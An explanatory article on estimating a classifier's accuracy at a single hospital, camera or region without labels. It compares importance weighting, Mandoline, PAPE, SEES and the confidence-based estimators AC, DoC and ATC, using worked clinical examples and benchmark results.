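# Estimating a Model's Accuracy Without Labels at a Single Hospital, Camera or Region

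## What is being estimated, and for which place?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as scans into "tumour" and "no tumour". Its accuracy is the share of inputs it sorts correctly. Measuring accuracy normally requires labels, the correct answers, which a doctor or another expert has to supply. Label-free accuracy estimation is machine-learning research on how to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data without labels, using the inputs and the classifier's outputs.

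A typical case is a hospital that has several thousand scans without diagnoses and must decide whether to use a model that other hospitals developed and validated. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a diagnostic system trained on patients in Beijing and Shanghai and now being considered for hospitals in Guangzhou. Label-free estimation applies when a hospital has plenty of images but no labels. If doctors labelled a sample of the images, the hospital could test the model directly, and if it had no images, it could only study general properties of the model and its training data.

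### Confidence, calibration and error

The labelled scans from Beijing and Shanghai are the source data, and the unlabelled scans from Guangzhou are the target data. A site is one place where the model is used, such as a single hospital, camera or region. A distribution shift is any difference between source and target in how inputs and labels occur together. For example, a new scanner that produces darker images causes a shift, and so does an older patient population with more disease. If the model gets 8,700 of 10,000 source scans right, its source accuracy is 87%, but because of the shift we can't assume it will be 87% accurate in Guangzhou.

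Most label-free methods start from the model's confidence. A neural network computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2 for "tumour" and 0 for "no tumour" become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so the model predicts "tumour" with a confidence of 0.88.

Whether that number is useful depends on the model's calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if a fraction p of its predictions with confidence p are correct. For example, of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. They found that the networks of that period were often overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, the mean confidence of a 110-layer network was well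 above its accuracy.

To estimate accuracy, it is enough that mean confidence equals accuracy, which is a weaker condition than calibration. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 80% are right, and 40 predictions at confidence 0.6, of which 70% are right. It is overconfident by 10 points in the first group and underconfident by 10 points in the second. These errors largely cancel, so its mean confidence of 0.78 is a good estimate of its 76% accuracy. They may not cancel if the mix of easy and hard scans changes.

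The usual repair for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one positive constant T, the temperature (*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, 2023). With T = 2, the scores 2 and 0 become 1 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.88 to 0.73. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the predictions and the accuracy don't either. Developers choose T on held-out labelled data, which here means source data. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the data used to fit the correction and the data used to test it come from the same distribution. A temperature that suits Beijing is therefore not guaranteed to suit Guangzhou. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) summarises earlier work which found that accuracy and calibration both get worse under distribution shift, which makes it harder to estimate the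 fall in one from the other.

Estimation error is estimated accuracy minus true accuracy, in percentage points. If a hospital's estimate is 87% and the truth is 72%, the error is +15 points. A positive error makes a model look safer than it is. Researchers usually summarise many test cases with the mean absolute error (MAE). Errors of +2, −4 and +12 points at three hospitals give an MAE of 6, but so would errors of 6 points at all three, so the MAE can hide a large error at one hospital. Researchers can calculate these figures because they have the target labels and hide them only from the estimator. A hospital without labels can't calculate its own error.

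### Estimating, ranking models and ranking sites

Papers in this field pursue three goals under similar names. The first is to estimate one model's accuracy at one site, as a percentage. The second is to rank several candidate models at one site. The third is to rank sites by how well one model will perform at each.

Each goal suits a different decision. A hospital that will accept the model only if its accuracy is above 85% needs an estimate of that percentage. A hospital that has already decided to use one of several models can use a ranking of the models. A vendor that has twenty client hospitals but can afford to send expert reviewers to only five can use a ranking of the sites.

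A method can succeed at one goal and fail at the others. The following table uses invented figures for two models and two hospitals.

| | True accuracy | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, hospital 1 | 90% | 80% | −10 |
| Model B, hospital 1 | 85% | 75% | −10 |
| Model A, hospital 2 | 70% | 95% | +25 |
| Model B, hospital 2 | 65% | 90% | +25 |

The estimates correctly rank model A above model B at both hospitals, but they wrongly put hospital 2 above hospital 1 for both models, and the percentages themselves are useless. Estimates can also be close to the true accuracies and still rank the models wrongly. If three models at a hospital have true accuracies of 81, 80 and 79% and the estimates are 79, 80 and 81%, no estimate is off by more than 2 points, but the ranking is reversed. That error would matter little to the hospital, since the models hardly differ.

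How researchers score a method shows which goal they have tested. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) distinguish evaluating one fixed model on many unlabelled test sets from ranking many models on a single unlabelled test set. They describe the first task as estimating accuracy, but they look for a score that correlates strongly with accuracy across test sets. They report R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line through the scores accounts for. If R² is high, someone who already knew the line could convert scores into accuracy percentages. Finding the line requires labelled data from several shifted test sets, and the hospital has no labelled data of its own.

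In *ODP-Bench*, a benchmark of ten prediction methods, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) concentrate on ranking models, because only a few of the methods estimate accuracy itself. The rest give a score that should rise and fall with accuracy. For each test set, they compute Spearman's rank correlation between the scores and true accuracies of many trained models. It is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They prefer it to R² partly because R² ignores direction. In one case, a score based on the network's raw outputs had an R² of 0.88 with accuracy but a rank correlation of −0.91, because better models tended to get lower scores when the method required higher ones. However, adding 20 points to every estimate would leave the rank correlation unchanged, so a high correlation doesn't show that a hospital can rely on the estimates to tell whether a model meets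 its accuracy threshold.

### What the standard test sets contain

To test an estimator, researchers need labelled data from several places, with the labels from some places withheld for scoring. These tests often use four image collections. The versions of Camelyon17, iWildCam and FMoW now in common use come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), and the present form of TerraIncognita comes from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020).

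| Test set | What the model classifies | Source data | Target data | Sites in the target set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or no tumour in patches of lymph-node tissue | 3 hospitals | 85,054 patches | 1 new hospital |
| iWildCam | Wildlife photographs, 182 classes including "empty" | 243 cameras | 42,791 photographs | 48 new cameras |
| FMoW | Satellite images, 62 types of building and land use | All regions, 2002–2013 | 22,108 images, 2016–2018 | 5 world regions |
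| TerraIncognita | Wildlife photographs, 10 classes | 3 camera locations | The remaining location | 1 location at a time |

Papers commonly call each of these "the shifted test set", but the first row covers one hospital and the second covers 48 cameras.

Camelyon17 comes closest to the hospital's own question. Koh and colleagues drew on ten tissue slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. They trained on three hospitals, used the fourth to select models, and kept the fifth, whose patches looked most distinctive, for the final test. Networks with standard training reached 93.2% accuracy on other patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Accuracy at the two new hospitals thus differed by almost 15 points, partly because Koh and colleagues stopped training when accuracy at the fourth was highest. Accuracy at the fifth hospital also had a standard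 deviation of 6.4 points across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed.

The Camelyon17 target set is large, but its 85,054 patches come from only ten slides. Koh and colleagues also balanced the patches so that half contain tumour, whereas tissue slides in practice are usually very unbalanced. *ODP-Bench* lists 90 trained models for Camelyon17, but a rank correlation across them is still evidence from only one hospital.

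iWildCam is a pooled set: it mixes many sites and yields one accuracy figure. Across the whole collection a camera contributes anywhere from 1 to 8,494 photographs, with a median of 194, so plain accuracy mostly reflects the busy cameras. Standard training gave 71.6% on the 48 target cameras. On another pool of 32 unseen cameras, set aside for validation, the same models reached only 62.7%. Koh and colleagues put this down partly to the share of empty pictures, which varies from camera to camera. If pools of that size can differ by 9 points, single cameras can presumably differ by a good deal more.

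In FMoW, the source and target data cover the same five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania), but the target images are later. Average accuracy on the target images was 53.0%, with 32.3% in Africa and between 55 and 59% in each of the other four regions. An estimate of 53% would be exactly right for the pooled target set but more than 20 points too high for a user in Africa. Source accuracy would not have predicted the low accuracy in Africa, because on the earlier images the same models did better there (69.1%) than in Asia, Europe or the Americas.

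The name TerraIncognita has been used both for a test set that pools several camera locations and for test sets from single locations. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) started with 57,868 images from 20 camera locations in the American Southwest and pooled nine unseen locations into one test set. With empty frames removed, their classifier got 19% of images wrong at locations it had trained on and 41% at the new ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz kept four locations and 24,788 images, and held out each location in turn. Standard training gave accuracies of 50.8, 42.5, 57.9 and 37.6%. The mean is 47.2%, which is about ten points off for two of the locations. Researchers still report the four locations separately, as *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) does. In *ODP-Bench*, however, Yu and colleagues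 average the rank correlations over the held-out locations, so their single figure for TerraIncognita describes a typical camera rather than any particular one.

### Accuracy-on-the-line

One regularity in such data looks at first as if it could settle the hospital's question. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many different models on the same source data, scored each on a labelled source test set and a labelled target test set, and plotted one accuracy against the other. On many pairs of source and target the points fell close to a straight line. The line is clearest after a probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100% by replacing each accuracy with the matching point on a standard normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 98% about 2). Writing Φ⁻¹ for the transform, the relation is

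Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

The fit had an R² of 0.996 over 219 models on ImageNet-V2, a re-collected version of ImageNet, and 0.984 over 162 models on FMoW. On iWildCam the relation was weaker and depended on pretraining. R² was 0.88 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines.

Where a line of this kind is tight and slopes upward, models rank in nearly the same order on the source and the target, so the model with the best source accuracy will also be at or near the top on the target. The ranking does not give a model's target accuracy, which also depends on the line's slope a and intercept b. Miller and colleagues needed target labels to find a and b, because they used the target accuracies of many models. If a model has 90% source accuracy and the line has slope 1, its target accuracy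 is 78% when b is −0.5 and 61% when b is −1. Source data alone cannot determine which value of b is correct. A hospital with enough labels to fit the line could use the same labels to test its model directly. Methods based on agreement between models try to estimate a and b from unlabelled data instead, but they work only if such a line exists. On Camelyon17 there was no clear line. Models with 95% accuracy at the source hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one.

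## When can accuracy be known without labels at all?

A model's accuracy at a new site depends on how often each kind of input occurs there and how often the model is right about each kind. Unlabelled data from the site show only how often each kind occurs. Working out how often the model is right requires the source data and an assumption about how the site differs from the source.

### One clinic, two accuracies

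Suppose a model predicts "ill" whenever a patient has a certain sign, such as a shadow on an X-ray. In the source data, half the patients are ill, and the sign appears in 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, so the model's accuracy there is 85%. At a new clinic, nobody has diagnosed the patients, but the sign appears in 27% of them, compared with 55% in the source data.

The sign may be rarer because fewer patients are ill, while ill and healthy patients look the same as before. This is prevalence shift, also called label shift, in which the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. If π is the share of patients who are ill, then 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.27, which gives π = 0.1. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill and 90 of them have the sign, while 900 are healthy and 180 of them have it. The model correctly classifies 90 ill and 720 healthy patients,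 so its accuracy is 81%. Of the 270 patients it classifies as ill, 90 (33%) are ill.

Alternatively, the clinic may see fewer patients with the sign, while a patient who has it is as likely to be ill as before. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. In the source data, 82% of patients with the sign are ill and 89% of those without it are healthy, so at the clinic 221 of the 270 patients with the sign are ill and 649 of the 730 without it are healthy. The model's accuracy is 87%, and 82% of its positive predictions are right.

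| Per 1,000 patients at the clinic | Prevalence shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| With the sign | 270 | 270 |
| Ill | 100 | 302 |
| Ill, with the sign | 90 | 221 |
| Healthy, without the sign | 720 | 649 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 87% |
| Positive predictions that are right | 33% | 82% |

The unlabelled data are the same in both columns, so collecting more unlabelled patients would not help a clinic tell which column applies. A clinic that requires 85% accuracy should reject the model in one case and accept it in the other. The last row matters more to a doctor who treats everyone the model classifies as ill, because under prevalence shift two-thirds of those patients are healthy.

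Other explanations fit the data too. If everyone with the sign were ill and everyone else healthy, accuracy would be 100%, and in the opposite case it would be 0%. The clinic would see the sign in 27% of its patients in both cases.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out prevalence shift. In this example, prevalence shift can only produce sign rates between 20% and 90%, so a rate of 10% would have ruled it out, whereas covariate shift is compatible with any rate. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, calls estimating class frequencies from unlabelled data an ill-posed problem in general, because many joint distributions of inputs and labels match the observed inputs perfectly.

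### The general result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this point in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. With unlimited data, we would know exactly how inputs and labels occur together at the source and how inputs occur at the target. Without further assumptions, we could then work out the target accuracy of any given classifier if and only if this knowledge also determined p_t(y|x), the probability of each label y given each input x at the target.

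One direction is simple arithmetic, because anyone who knows p_t(y|x) can calculate the model's accuracy by averaging the probability that its prediction is correct for each target input.

For the other direction, suppose two versions of p_t(y|x) both fit everything that is known. A classifier could predict "healthy" wherever version 1 gives illness a higher probability than version 2 does, and "ill" wherever it gives a lower one. This classifier would be wrong more often under version 1 on every input where the versions differ, so its accuracy would be lower under version 1. Nothing in the data shows which accuracy is the true one.

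Anyone who knew p_t(y|x) could also build the best possible classifier for the site by predicting the most likely label for each input. Garg and colleagues conclude that finding a classifier's accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier.

The theorem is about arbitrary classifiers, and a particular classifier can be an exception. If the sign appeared in 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, and half the source patients were ill, the model's accuracy at the clinic would be 90% under either prevalence shift or covariate shift. But if 18% of the clinic's patients had the sign, the share of positive predictions that are right would be 50% under prevalence shift and 90% under covariate shift.

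So no single method works for every shift. An estimator uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target data, so it must give the same estimate whenever those data are the same. At the clinic, the same data fit an accuracy of 87% under covariate shift and 81% under prevalence shift, so any estimate is wrong under at least one of them. Garg and colleagues point out that their confidence-based method, average thresholded confidence, must also fail on some shifts.

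### Weighting the source data

If covariate shift does hold, the standard estimator is importance weighting. It gives each labelled source example a weight w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x), how common its input is at the target divided by how common it is at the source. Estimated accuracy is the weighted share of source examples that the model gets right. In the clinic example, patients with the sign get a weight of 0.27/0.55 = 0.49, and the others get 0.73/0.45 = 1.62. The model is right about ill patients with the sign, who are 45% of source patients, and healthy patients without it, who are 40%. Its estimated accuracy at the target is therefore 0.45 × 0.49 + 0.40 × 1.62 ≈ 87%.

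With real data, the two frequencies are usually unknown. A common solution is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If this classifier gives an input probability h of coming from the target, the input's weight is h/(1 − h) times the number of source examples divided by the number of target examples.

*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) describes covariate shift as a difference in "case-mix" between populations. This difference makes source accuracy a biased estimate of accuracy in the new population when it involves characteristics associated with the model's errors. For example, the estimate will be too high if the new population is older and the model makes more mistakes on older patients.

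Under prevalence shift, the weights depend on the label instead, with w(y) = p_t(y)/p_s(y). For the clinic, ill patients get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and healthy ones 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which gives an estimated accuracy of 81%. The estimator finds the target class frequencies from how often the model predicts each class for each true class at the source and how often it predicts each class at the target. The equation for π above is the two-class case.

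For a unique solution, *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) requires the model's average outputs for the different classes to be linearly independent. With two classes, the sign must be more common in one than in the other. If half of the ill and half of the healthy had the sign, the sign rate would be 50% at any prevalence. A small difference makes the estimate sensitive to sampling error. With sign rates of 55% and 45%, an error of 2 points in the clinic's sign rate would shift the estimated prevalence by 20 points. With rates of 90% and 20%, it would shift the estimate by about 3 points.

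### Mandoline

Importance weighting becomes unreliable when inputs have many dimensions, as images do, because the weights are hard to estimate and a few source examples can dominate the result. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) has users describe what they think has changed by writing "slicing functions", which are yes-or-no rules such as "is this image blurry?" or "does this sentence contain 'not'?". It compares how often each answer occurs in the source and target data and weights the source examples accordingly. Users can also state how reliable each rule is, and the algorithm corrects for the expected mistakes.

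In one experiment, the model classified photographs of faces as male or female. The researchers blurred 1% of the source images and 30% of the target images. The model was right on 97.5% of the sharp images and 91% of the blurry ones, so its accuracy fell from 97.4% on the source images to 95.6% on the target images. With the blur label as its only rule, Mandoline estimated the target accuracy with an average error of 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.53 for ordinary importance weighting. The test favoured Mandoline because the researchers had created the shift and knew exactly which rule would capture it. Ordinary weighting was slightly more accurate than Mandoline on a second task of this kind, which involved toxic comments.

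In another experiment, the shift could be described only in part. Eight models judged whether one sentence follows from another. The source sentences came from a single genre and the target sentences from several. The rules used only the models' outputs (the predicted class and its uncertainty).

| Estimate of target accuracy | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy, unchanged | 6.2 points | 15.6 points |
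| Ordinary importance weighting | 5.5 points | 17.9 points |
| Mandoline | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |

The result depends heavily on the rules. On a harder version of the same task, Mandoline's average error was 16.9 points with one rule and 5.9 with a fuller set. Adding the output of ordinary importance weighting as a further rule reduced it to 0.6. Without labels, a hospital could not tell how large an error its own rules would leave.

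Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the error with three parts, which come from relevant changes the rules miss, uncorrected mistakes in the rules, and limited data. Collecting more source data reduces only the third. Mandoline also requires that the probability of each label given the input stay the same, so in the clinic example it would estimate 87% accuracy even if the true accuracy were 81%.

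### PAPE

Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE) uses the same kind of weights to correct the model's confidence. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues designed it for models that sort tabular data, such as patient records, into two classes (*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, 2024).

A calibrated model can lose its calibration under covariate shift because different inputs can receive the same score. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 for "ill" to two equally large groups of source patients, and 90% of the younger group and 70% of the older group are ill, so the score is right on average. At a site where 80% of the patients with this score are older, only 74% of them are ill.

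PAPE first trains a classifier to tell source from target inputs and turns its outputs into weights. It then uses the weighted source data to fit a new calibration curve from the model's scores to the true labels. In the example above, this curve would turn 0.8 into 0.74. PAPE applies the curve to the model's scores at the target. If the corrected probability of "ill" is c, a prediction of "ill" has probability c of being right and a prediction of "healthy" has probability 1 − c. The estimated accuracy is the average of these probabilities over the target predictions.

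Białek and colleagues prove that this estimate's error is at most the calibration error of the corrected scores at the target, but measuring that calibration error requires target labels.

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data, with five prediction tasks in each of the 50 states. They trained models on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on 2016 and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. After exclusions, this gave 959 combinations of model and dataset. They report each method's average error as a multiple of the standard error, which is the typical random variation in accuracy between batches of that size, or about 0.9 points for a model with 80% accuracy. The average error was 0.97 standard errors for PAPE and 1.04 for importance weighting, while assuming that accuracy had not changed gave 1.62. Random variation alone would produce about 0.8,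 so PAPE had little room for improvement.

However, each model was tested only in the state where it was trained. The test shows that PAPE can track a model's performance through two years of change in one place, which is easier than predicting its performance in a new place. Białek and colleagues also say that PAPE works best on data with few dimensions and will not work if the probability of the label given the input changes.

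*Entropic Projection Alignment*, a newer method for tabular data, weights the source data to match selected statistics of the target inputs while keeping the weighted data as close as possible to the original, which helps prevent extreme weights. But better weights can make an estimate more precise only if the assumption behind the estimate holds, and they can't be used to test that assumption.

### SEES

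Tasche examines an assumption called factorizable joint shift, in which each example's weight is the product of a factor for its input and a factor for its label. Covariate shift and prevalence shift are both special cases, so a hospital that doesn't know which of the two it faces could assume factorizable joint shift instead. But this assumption is too broad to settle the clinic's question, because both columns of the table satisfy it.

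*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) proposes a narrower assumption called sparse joint shift. The labels and a few input features may change together, but among cases with the same label and the same values of those features, the distribution of the other features must stay the same. Suppose a new virus variant mostly infects older people. Age and infection then change together, but people of a given age and infection status have the same symptoms as before. If symptoms become much more common among older people and slightly more common among younger people, those increases show how much infection has risen in each group.

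Their method, SEES, does not require knowing in advance that age is the feature that changed. It searches for weights that depend on the label and a few features, and that make the weighted source data match the target inputs. It then uses the weights to estimate accuracy.

The researchers tested SEES on COVID-19 data. In the source data, 40% of each age group tested positive. In the target data, they raised this to 80% of the older group and 50% of the younger group. The model's accuracy differed by 15.5 points between source and target. SEES estimated a difference of 16.7 points, while a method for prevalence shift estimated 26.3 and a method for covariate shift estimated 1.6. SEES also correctly identified age as the changed feature, although the researchers had built the shift to fit its assumption.

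The test more relevant to a new site used real differences between US states. The researchers trained a model in one state and estimated its accuracy in another. For predicting employment, the typical error in the estimate (root mean square, averaged over all pairs of states) was about 3 points with SEES and 5.2 with either of the older methods. For income, the error was 1.9 or 2.4 points with SEES, depending on the version, and 3.0 and 3.4 with the older methods.

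SEES has a unique answer only if no more than half of the features change and the remaining ones differ enough between the classes. With only one feature, as at the clinic, that feature cannot change along with the label, so sparse joint shift reduces to prevalence shift. Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, also found inconsistencies in the SEES algorithms that could keep them from finding the best solution, and suggests improvements.

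### Inputs that the source data lack

All of these methods learn from labelled source examples, so they have no basis for estimating accuracy on kinds of input that the source data lack. Suppose 10% of the new clinic's patients have a test result that never occurs in the source data, and the estimated accuracy for the other 90% is 87%. The model could be right about all of that 10% or none of them, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 78% to 88%. Importance weighting leaves these patients out, because no source example represents them, and still produces a single figure with no indication of this range.

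With images, the problem can affect the whole dataset. If a hospital's scanner gives every image a slightly different colour, a classifier can learn to tell source from target images perfectly. It then gives every source image a near-zero probability of coming from the target, so the weights depend on tiny, meaningless differences between those probabilities.

Mandoline can avoid this if users write no rule about the scanner. Chen and colleagues simulated a feature that was rare in the source data, present in every target example and irrelevant to the model's accuracy. When the feature was rare enough, ordinary importance weighting had an error larger than the actual difference between source and target accuracy. Mandoline ignored the feature and had almost no error. But a hospital can't assume its scanner is irrelevant, because it is trying to find out whether the model works on that scanner's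 images.

### Judging the assumption at each site

The choice between assumptions therefore has to rest on knowledge of the site. Tasche notes that researchers often choose between prevalence shift and covariate shift by the direction of cause and effect. At the clinic, the choice could depend on how patients arrive. If the source hospitals treated referred patients and the clinic screens the general population, illness will be rarer at the clinic. As long as ill patients look the same in both places, this is prevalence shift and the model's accuracy is 81%. If instead local doctors send most patients with the sign to another hospital, the clinic will see the sign less often, but patients who have it will be as likely to be ill as those at the source hospitals. This is covariate shift, and the accuracy is 87%.

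Other differences break both assumptions. If one hospital records borderline lesions as tumours and another doesn't, the same image can have different labels in the two places, and the images within each class differ as well. This difference can't be detected from unlabelled images. A new scanner changes how images of both ill and healthy patients look, which violates the prevalence shift assumption. If a shade of grey that indicated healthy tissue on the old scanner indicates a tumour on the new one, the covariate shift assumption fails too.

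Referral patterns, labelling practice and equipment can differ between hospitals that use the same model. A vendor might show that covariate shift was a good assumption at ten hospitals, but the eleventh could still label borderline cases differently.

Local records can help even if they contain no diagnoses for the patients in question. If the clinic estimated from a disease register that about 10% of its patients are ill, that would support prevalence shift, while an estimate of 30% would support covariate shift. An estimate of 20% would fit neither, and without another assumption the clinic could conclude only that the model's accuracy is between 53% and 93%.

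## How is accuracy estimated from a model's own confidence?

A hospital that can't tell which kind of shift it faces may prefer a confidence-based method, which needs only the model's source accuracy and its outputs on source and target data. Such methods don't require a second model, retraining or a description of what has changed. Each method still makes an assumption about how confidence relates to accuracy at the new site, and the hospital can't check that assumption without labels.

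A hypothetical example shows how the three most common methods differ. Suppose a model is right on 90% of source cases, with a mean confidence of 94%. At a new hospital, its mean confidence is 86%. Its confidence is below a certain threshold on 10% of the source cases and 25% of the new hospital's cases.

### Average confidence

Average confidence (AC) takes the mean confidence on target data as the accuracy:

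estimated accuracy = mean over target inputs x of maxₖ pₖ(x),

where pₖ(x) is the probability that the model gives to class k. For the new hospital, the estimate is 86%. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) attributes the method to Hendrycks and Gimpel.

AC is correct if mean confidence equals accuracy on the target data. There is reason to doubt this here, because mean confidence was already 4 points above accuracy on the source data. Temperature scaling could remove that gap on the source data, but the same temperature may not suit the new hospital.

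### Difference of confidences

Difference of confidences (DoC) uses only the change in confidence. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed it after noticing that AC was usually too optimistic. The estimate is

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (mean source confidence − mean target confidence).

For the new hospital this gives 90 − (94 − 86) = 82%, which is AC's 86% minus the 4 points of overconfidence found at the source. DoC therefore assumes that the model is exactly as overconfident at the new site as at the source. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents DoC as a constant correction to every confidence score and adds a version with a separate correction for each predicted class.

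DoC and AC give the same estimate when mean confidence equals accuracy on the source data. Temperature scaling brings those two values close together, so DoC and AC often have similar errors on a temperature-scaled model.

Guillory and colleagues also developed a version for people who have labelled data from several shifted test sets. For each set, they calculate how far confidence and accuracy fell from their source values, and they fit a straight line that predicts one fall from the other. Suppose that accuracy fell by 1.5 points for every point of confidence in those sets. The new hospital's 8-point fall in confidence would then mean a 12-point fall in accuracy, to 78%. This version drops the assumption of constant overconfidence, but it assumes that the new hospital lies on the same line as the labelled sets. (Guillory and colleagues call the regression version "DoC" and the plain one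 "DoC-Feat". Later papers mostly use "DoC" for the plain version, as the rest of this section does.)

They tested the methods on 12 kinds of network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The six target sets included video frames, sketches and artistic renditions of the same classes. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 points. The average error was 9.2 points for AC, 7.2 for DoC and 5.0 for the regression version, which they fitted on photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar corruptions.

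The results of the regression depended on which labelled sets it was fitted on. It helped less, and in one case not at all, for networks that had been trained on artificial corruptions. The hardest target set was ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong. On that set, the regression version was off by 39 points when fitted on artificial corruptions and by 29 when fitted on natural shifts.

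### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, counts cases instead of averaging their confidence. It has two steps:

1. On labelled source data, find the threshold t for which the share of cases scoring below t equals the model's error rate.
2. On target data, take the share of cases scoring at or above t as the estimated accuracy.

In the example, the source error rate is 10%, so t is the confidence level below which 10% of source cases fall. At the new hospital, 25% of cases fall below t, so the estimated accuracy is 75%.

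ATC's estimate is correct when the number of errors above the threshold equals the number of correct predictions below it, even if neither number is zero. Suppose the model gets 10 of 100 source cases wrong, and 10 cases fall below the threshold. If 5 of those 10 are wrong, the other 5 errors must be above the threshold, so there are 5 errors above it and 5 correct predictions below it. Step 1 guarantees that the two numbers are equal on the source data. At the new site both may be larger, but the estimate is still correct if they are equal. If there are more errors above the threshold than correct predictions below it, ATC overestimates accuracy.

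Garg and colleagues tried two scores. The first is maximum confidence, which AC averages. The second is negative entropy, Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for one image, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for another. Maximum confidence is 0.6 for both, but negative entropy is −0.67 for the first and −0.95 for the second. The second prediction counts as less certain because the remaining probability is split between two classes.

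With only two classes, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", both scores put the cases in the same order, so they give the same ATC estimate. Temperature scaling doesn't change that order, so it doesn't change the estimate either.

### Why the three estimates differ

| Method | Estimated accuracy | Correct if mean confidence at the new hospital is too high by |
|---|---|---|
| AC | 86% | 0 points |
| DoC | 82% | 4 points |
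| ATC | 75% | 11 points |

A hospital that requires 80% accuracy would accept the model on the first two estimates and reject it on the third.

DoC and ATC give different estimates because they count a case that has become uncertain differently. Suppose 90% of source cases have a confidence of 0.98 and 10% have 0.58, which gives the mean of 94%. At the new hospital, 75% have 0.98 and 25% have 0.50, so the mean falls to 86%. When a case moves from 0.98 to 0.50, DoC counts about half an error because confidence has fallen by 0.48, while ATC counts a whole error because the case has crossed the threshold.

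Counting a prediction as a whole error may seem wrong when it has an even chance of being right. Suppose again that at the source the model was wrong on half of the uncertain cases and on 5 of the 90 confident ones. If those rates held at the new hospital, 12.5 of the 25 uncertain cases and about 4 of the 75 confident ones would be wrong, and accuracy would be 83%. This calculation is importance weighting with confidence as the only feature, and it supports DoC.

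If half of the uncertain predictions are wrong, ATC's estimate of 75% accuracy is correct only if 12.5 of the 75 confident predictions are also wrong. The error rate among confident predictions would then have risen from 6% to 17%. ATC therefore works well when a shift that makes more predictions uncertain also produces more confident mistakes. The unlabelled data reveal the increase in uncertain predictions but not the increase in confident mistakes.

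### The 2022 tests of ATC

Garg and colleagues used source data to train image and text classifiers and to adjust them by temperature scaling. They then applied each model, unchanged, to many target sets and compared the estimated accuracies with the true ones. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points for one type of image network.

| Target data | AC | DoC | ATC, maximum confidence | ATC, negative entropy |
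|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, later years | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar subgroups | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 | 18.3 |

The FMoW result is the most relevant to single sites. For each of two later periods, it has one target set per world region and one for all five regions together, making 12 in total. But the 2.7-point error is an average over those sets, so it doesn't show how large the error was for Africa, where models do worst. None of the datasets involved a new hospital or a new wildlife camera.

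ATC also depended less on temperature scaling. Without it, the FMoW error was 33.5 points for AC, 5.9 for DoC and 3.0 for ATC with negative entropy. Neither of ATC's two scores, maximum confidence and negative entropy, was always better. On artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, ATC's error was 2.5 points with maximum confidence and 4.9 with negative entropy.

The last four rows come from BREEDS, a set of tests that groups ImageNet's classes into broader ones. A model might be trained on some breeds in the class "dog" and tested on others. ATC's errors were much larger on these new subgroups, but still smaller than those of AC and DoC. A model can confidently mistake an unfamiliar breed for another animal, and ATC counts each confident mistake as a correct prediction. A hospital could have the same problem with a tumour type that no source hospital had treated.

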